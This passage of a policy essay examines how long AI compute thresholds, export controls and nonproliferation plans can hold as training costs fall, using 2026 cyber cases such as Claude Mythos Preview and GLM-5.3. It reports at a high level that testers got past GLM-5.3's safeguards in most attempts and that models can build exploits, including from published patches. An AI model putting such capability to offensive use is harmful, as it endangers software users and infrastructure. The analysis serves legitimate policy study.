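Epoch AI estimated the lag at about four months in May 2026, and in July the UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months for hacking and other cyber tasks. Gundlach and colleagues also give "a few months". By comparison, at the sixfold rate with cheaper hardware included, the cost of training would take a little over three years to fall a thousandfold.

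The leading companies are about as close to one another. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within 0.2 units of each other on its capability scale, while the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, so the tenth model was roughly four months behind the first.

The lag between rival companies is short because they have money and talent, and it will probably stay short as long as several of them compete. The open-weight lag also depends on developers choosing to pay for a model and release its weights for free. It could lengthen quickly if they stopped publishing, which could not be predicted from cost trends.

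Where an actor can run the model matters too. A cloud company can refuse a customer or watch for misuse, but nobody sees what happens on a graphics card at home. Whether a model runs well on one card depends mostly on its size. Compressed to half a byte each, the 30 billion parameters in Qwen3-30B-A3B take up about 15 gigabytes, which fits on an expensive gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The 72 billion in Qwen2.5-72B take up 36 gigabytes, which is too much for that card. Within eight months, performance that had needed a larger machine fitted on a consumer card. Qwen2.5-72B was not the best model in the world when it came out, so the lag behind the frontier was longer.

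These lags are all measured with benchmarks, and small models have the most to gain from training aimed at particular tests. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports that Epoch AI acknowledges in its own price study that a laboratory can raise a model's score without improving it equally at real tasks. When Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office in November 2026, none met the standard it expects of an employee, not even the two that led its capability index. If followers tune their models to tests more than leaders do, the real lag is longer than the measured one.

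Price trends for general models may not reassure a government worried about one particular capability, because they are of very little use for predicting when an actor could afford a specialised model. An actor who wants to do one harmful thing doesn't need a model that is good at everything, and a specialised model can be far cheaper to train. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, a general language model from the same year.

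## How many years can limits on AI hold?

Lawmakers wrote the compute limits in AI law for large general models, and a specialised model such as AlphaFold takes too little computing to train to reach any of them. The European Union, California and New York have each set a number of training operations above which a developer takes on extra duties, but none of them bans training a model. Such a limit is therefore useful only until a developer can offer the same capability without the duties.

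### The limits in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as a systemic risk, based on criteria such as its benchmark results or number of users.

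The Commission can change the limit through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, and says the limit should reflect "the state of the art".

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its limit at 10^26 operations. Many of its duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A state department must recommend updates to these definitions every year, but the legislature has to pass them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also sets its limit at 10^26 in the statute itself.

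Suppose a capability takes 10^26 operations to train today. It fits under the European limit once better methods have cut that number tenfold, which takes ln(10)/g years. Cheaper chips make no difference, because the limits are set in operations, not dollars. The values of g below are roughly the measured pace of pre-training, the estimate for leading developers, and the highest estimate for followers.

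| Yearly fall in operations needed | From 10^26 to 10^25 | From 10^26 to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Sixtyfold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

In California and New York, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will fall outside the limits almost at once. The middle column applies there to a capability that takes 10^27 operations. The right-hand column is relevant to a proposed treaty, discussed below.

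Some strong models were never above the limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) estimates that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Both are below even the European limit.

Officials could lower a limit every year to keep covering the same capability, but each cut would make it apply to more developers. Bernardi and colleagues cite a count of 56 models, from 29 organisations, that had used more compute than GPT-3 by 2024. GPT-3 was one of the largest models when it came out in 2020, so a limit set at its level would have gone from covering a few wealthy laboratories to dozens of developers in four years.

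The European wording, by contrast, suits a rule aimed at frontier models, because its limit reflects the state of the art. Such a limit would release older models from the duties once they are no longer exceptional, even if they are still dangerous.

### Compute spent after training

Developers increasingly improve models after the main training run, and the laws partly account for this. California's count of training compute includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that a developer applies to an existing model. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the original developer's role only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, a third is 3.3 × 10^24, nearly as much as the estimated total for training DeepSeek-R1. A much smaller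 modification could still add a dangerous skill.

No limit counts the compute that a model uses when it runs. If letting a model think for longer makes it perform as well as one trained with m times as much compute, the training operations needed for that performance immediately fall by a factor of m, and the limit lasts ln(m)/g fewer years. At the sixfold rate, the 1.3 years in the table fall to 0.7 if m is 3 and to zero if m is 10.

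Lawmakers could also try to limit the compute used to run AI models, but the amounts are tiny. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. The better one, GPT-6.2 Astra, typically used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168 a run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Even at ten trillion operations per token, a run would take less than a hundred-thousandth of 10^26 operations. A limit low enough to cover such a run would also cover an enormous number of ordinary jobs.

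The cost of running a model is not much of a barrier either. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the price of a 100-million-token attempt at another simulated network. An attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model also got the least far, but almost any attacker could afford any of them.

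### The export rule on model weights

In January 2025, days before it left office, the Biden administration published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It included the first US export control on model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with exceptions for firms based in the United States and close allies.

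The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. Its limit could therefore rise above 10^26 as open-weight models improved, but could not fall below it. This kind of indexing gives up the least control.

The moving part of the rule would have done little at first. Training DeepSeek-R1 had taken about a twenty-fifth of 10^26 operations. If officials compared models by training compute, no closed model above 10^26 would have qualified for the exemption until an open-weight developer had used as much. Open-weight developers were catching up largely through better methods, which a comparison of compute would miss, so the rule could have kept restricting closed models after open ones had matched their capabilities.

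The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying, so nobody found out how long its limits would have held.

### Should governments try to stop dangerous models from spreading?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case for keeping AI that could help with bioweapons or attacks on infrastructure away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. For rival great powers, it proposes deterrence instead, based on the threat of sabotaging each other's AI projects.

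Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways to limit AI. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smuggling, much as they track fissile material. Developers would guard model weights against theft. AI companies would also build in safeguards to detect and refuse harmful requests, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to the screening of DNA orders.

Toner accepts most of the argument behind this. She agrees that AI could soon make catastrophic attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society isn't ready. But she thinks restricting access is the wrong basis for policy for more than a couple of years, because preventing AI-aided attacks on power grids or with engineered viruses is a fixed-capability target.

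She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Chip controls face the same problem. If a capability takes 10,000 chips to train today and the compute needed falls sixfold a year, it would take about 1,700 of the same chips after one year, 46 after three and one or two after five. By then, a chip-tracking system would have to follow individual chips, and newer chips would make this happen sooner.

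Toner makes an exception for controls aimed at frontier AI. She thinks chip export controls can't stop someone from running eight processors in a basement, but can realistically limit how many players can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. Her argument also leaves out the danger that an AI system escapes human control, because societies have no experience of adapting to that.

She would use the adaptation buffer to build defences against misuse. She thinks modest restrictions, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, would lengthen the buffer by delaying its end, and better forecasts of which dangerous capabilities are coming would lengthen it by making it start earlier. She thought the buffer for AI help with known pathogens had begun by early 2025, when OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help. If so, the American rules on DNA screening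 will take full effect more than two years into the buffer.

Toner finds that when she presses people who call for nonproliferation, some of them mean a delay of a year or two that gives defenders time to prepare. Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that they want more than that.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further than Toner in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think that restricting access gains a few months at most, and that a government wanting a longer delay would have to keep extending its powers, first to open-weight models and then to what researchers may publish. They would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand an attack and recover from it, because a defense that relies on a single barrier fails completely when a breakthrough makes models cheaper to train.

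Their main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that tests software by bombarding it with unexpected inputs. Fuzzers have found flaws faster than people for years. Anyone can download them, and they became a standard tool for defenders, who know their own systems better than outsiders do. The comparison is imperfect because a fuzzer mostly detects that something broke, and an expert then has to work out how to exploit it, while the newest AI models can do both.

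Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is hard to build. Hospitals, schools, power grids and small government offices have weak defences, and protecting them takes money, legislation and agencies that work together. They admit that the US federal government is bad at this, and suggest that restrictions on a few AI companies look attractive partly because a president can impose them alone.

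### What defenders did with the time they had in 2026

Hacking is the first real test of these positions. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish by itself. Anthropic gave the model to trusted defenders, through a program named Project Glasswing, rather than releasing it to the public. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic publication.

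In August the Chinese company Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, a set of tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 (Kumari 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. On this test the buffer lasted between four and five months.

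Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Zhipu, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a broader measure, an Epoch AI index, which puts GLM-5.3 further behind. GLM-5.3 scored about as well on it as the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two measures differ on whether the buffer had fully closed, but both put the lag in months.

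Officials had little warning of the date. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, but cautioned that the estimate didn't show whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's sudden jump. The same month, AISI and CAISI, a US government testing centre, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that another new Chinese model was well below the frontier, only a few weeks before GLM-5.3 came out.

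The 10,000 vulnerabilities found are the most impressive result of the buffer, but a flaw stays dangerous until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. British figures are a better measure because they cover fixes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, government staff used frontier AI at internal events to find over 400 flaws in public-sector software, which the government then patched. The government's vulnerability-monitoring service had also helped cut the time taken to fix a known weakness from 50 days to eight.

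In a buffer of four and a half months, a team that takes eight days over each round of fixes can complete about 17 rounds, compared with fewer than three if each round takes 50 days. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible, gave the 50-day and eight-day figures in October, so some of the work may have come after GLM-5.3's release. The monitoring service already existed, which supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that ordinary investment in resilience helps whenever the threat arrives.

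Slower measures were not ready in time. In October the British government was still preparing a national cyber plan and amendments to a security bill. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published advice in December, and its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, acknowledged that none of it was new. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the steps, which include fixing vulnerabilities within hours, keeping tested backups and taking old systems offline if nobody can patch them. An organisation can't replace those old systems in four months unless it has already planned to.

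A buffer also helps only people who have access to the closed models. The Trump administration temporarily blocked testing bodies outside the United States from seeing the newest ones, but AISI had resumed testing by October.

Developers of open-source software often publish a security fix before most users receive it, and attackers can use cheap models to exploit the flaw in the meantime. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from published Firefox fixes and produce a working attack before the update reached users, for about $1,000 of compute. Defenders who find more flaws therefore also publish more clues for attackers, unless they shorten the time between writing a fix and delivering it.

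### Did the delay prevent anything?

In late October 2026, a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October", and the emergency teams that deal with hacks were reportedly stretched. Weeks earlier, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had been open-weight from April. He expected that this would have led to more attacks, but not to a sudden change in the level of risk. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by this view but says he is nervous about it. He argues that the disruption so far has mostly hit companies that run large digital services, and that public infrastructure has not gone down.

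Lambert's evidence comes from the period after GLM-5.3's release, when defenders had already had Mythos Preview for months. It can't show what would have happened if attackers had received Mythos Preview on the same day as defenders. The rush of disclosures is also ambiguous, because a published vulnerability may be one that a defender found first.

Weight security, safeguards and trade restrictions would have done little to stop GLM-5.3. Guarding weights against theft doesn't help when the developer releases them publicly. Anthropic's testers got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The United States put Zhipu, the model's developer, on its trade blacklist in January 2025, but the company still built the model.

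Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that this shows how little of their plan governments had adopted. They argue that every country has an interest in keeping such tools from terrorists, and the Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from releasing the weights of models that are good at hacking. Such a ban would lengthen the buffer far more than tighter chip controls would, but it would have to apply to developers everywhere, and it would take away the tools that many defenders can afford.

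Toner's plan fits the events better, but her "couple of years" was too long for hacking. She had warned that a buffer might be too short for the work that has to be done during it, and that is close to what happened with all work that takes longer than a software patch. Kapoor and Narayanan's "few months" was accurate, but most of their program needs new laws and budgets, so it had to begin before anyone had seen Mythos Preview.

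The next buffer has already begun. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security reports AISI's reservations that the models had their safeguards switched off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting point than AISI had intended. If the lag of four to seven months holds, open-weight models will reach this level between April and July 2027, counting from the December report, or sooner, counting from OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra.

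### Slowing the research itself

All of these proposals take the falling cost of a capability as given. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to reduce g itself. Their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until developers know how to build it safely. They think this could take decades.

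The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The chip rule helps enforce the ban, because 16 H100s working at half their rated speed would need two to four years to perform 10^24 operations.

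A compute limit would not last for decades on its own. At the sixfold rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^24 after 2.6 years. For the hundredfold gap to last 20 years, the compute needed would have to fall by about a fifth each year (g of about 0.23) instead of by five-sixths. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research into better training methods and research that would undermine the agreement's inspections.

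Toner's objection to fixed-capability targets applies to a halt, even though she exempts the risk of losing control of AI, because a halt turns the frontier into a fixed target. It has to keep one level of capability out of reach permanently, or until the safety problem is solved, and anything that lowers the cost of reaching that level makes this harder. But nobody has built a superintelligence, so followers have no working example to copy and there is no way to know how much compute one would take.

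Research is harder to police than chips. Scher and colleagues point to the restrictions that governments already place on nuclear and chemical weapons research, but nuclear inspectors could also count fissile material. A better training method may be a few pages of mathematics that one person can test and another can copy. Methods already published would also remain available under a ban, so developers behind the frontier would keep improving for some time by adopting them.

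The compute limit might also slow research on algorithms, without anyone having to inspect researchers' notes. In the experiments described in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, algorithms had improved less at small scales than at large ones. If new methods show their benefits mainly in large runs, banning those runs would make the methods harder to develop.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, raises a different difficulty. A halt is mainly meant to give safety researchers time, and they need to experiment on capable AI systems. Whoever decides which experiments count as safety research gains a great deal of power over the technology. Carlsmith still favours preparing the means to slow AI development, because in some realistic cases there may be no safe alternative.

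How long a pause can last also depends on who joins it. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, the pause would probably gain a couple of years. They concede that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement.

Carlsmith thinks countries may have more reason to hold back than it seems. In his example, each of two countries sees a 50% risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, it makes sense to race, because that lowers the risk from 60% to 50%. If the rival is holding back, racing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so a country that believes these numbers would hold back too. A government that thinks the risk is negligible would race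 whatever the other did.

Suppose countries signed the agreement, but its research restrictions failed and methods kept improving sixfold a year. The agreement allows its members to change the limits, and they would have to lower the ban's threshold from 10^24 operations to 10^22 within 2.6 years to keep covering the same capability. A group of 16 H100s could finish a run of 10^22 operations in one to two weeks, so the members would also have to monitor much smaller groups of chips.
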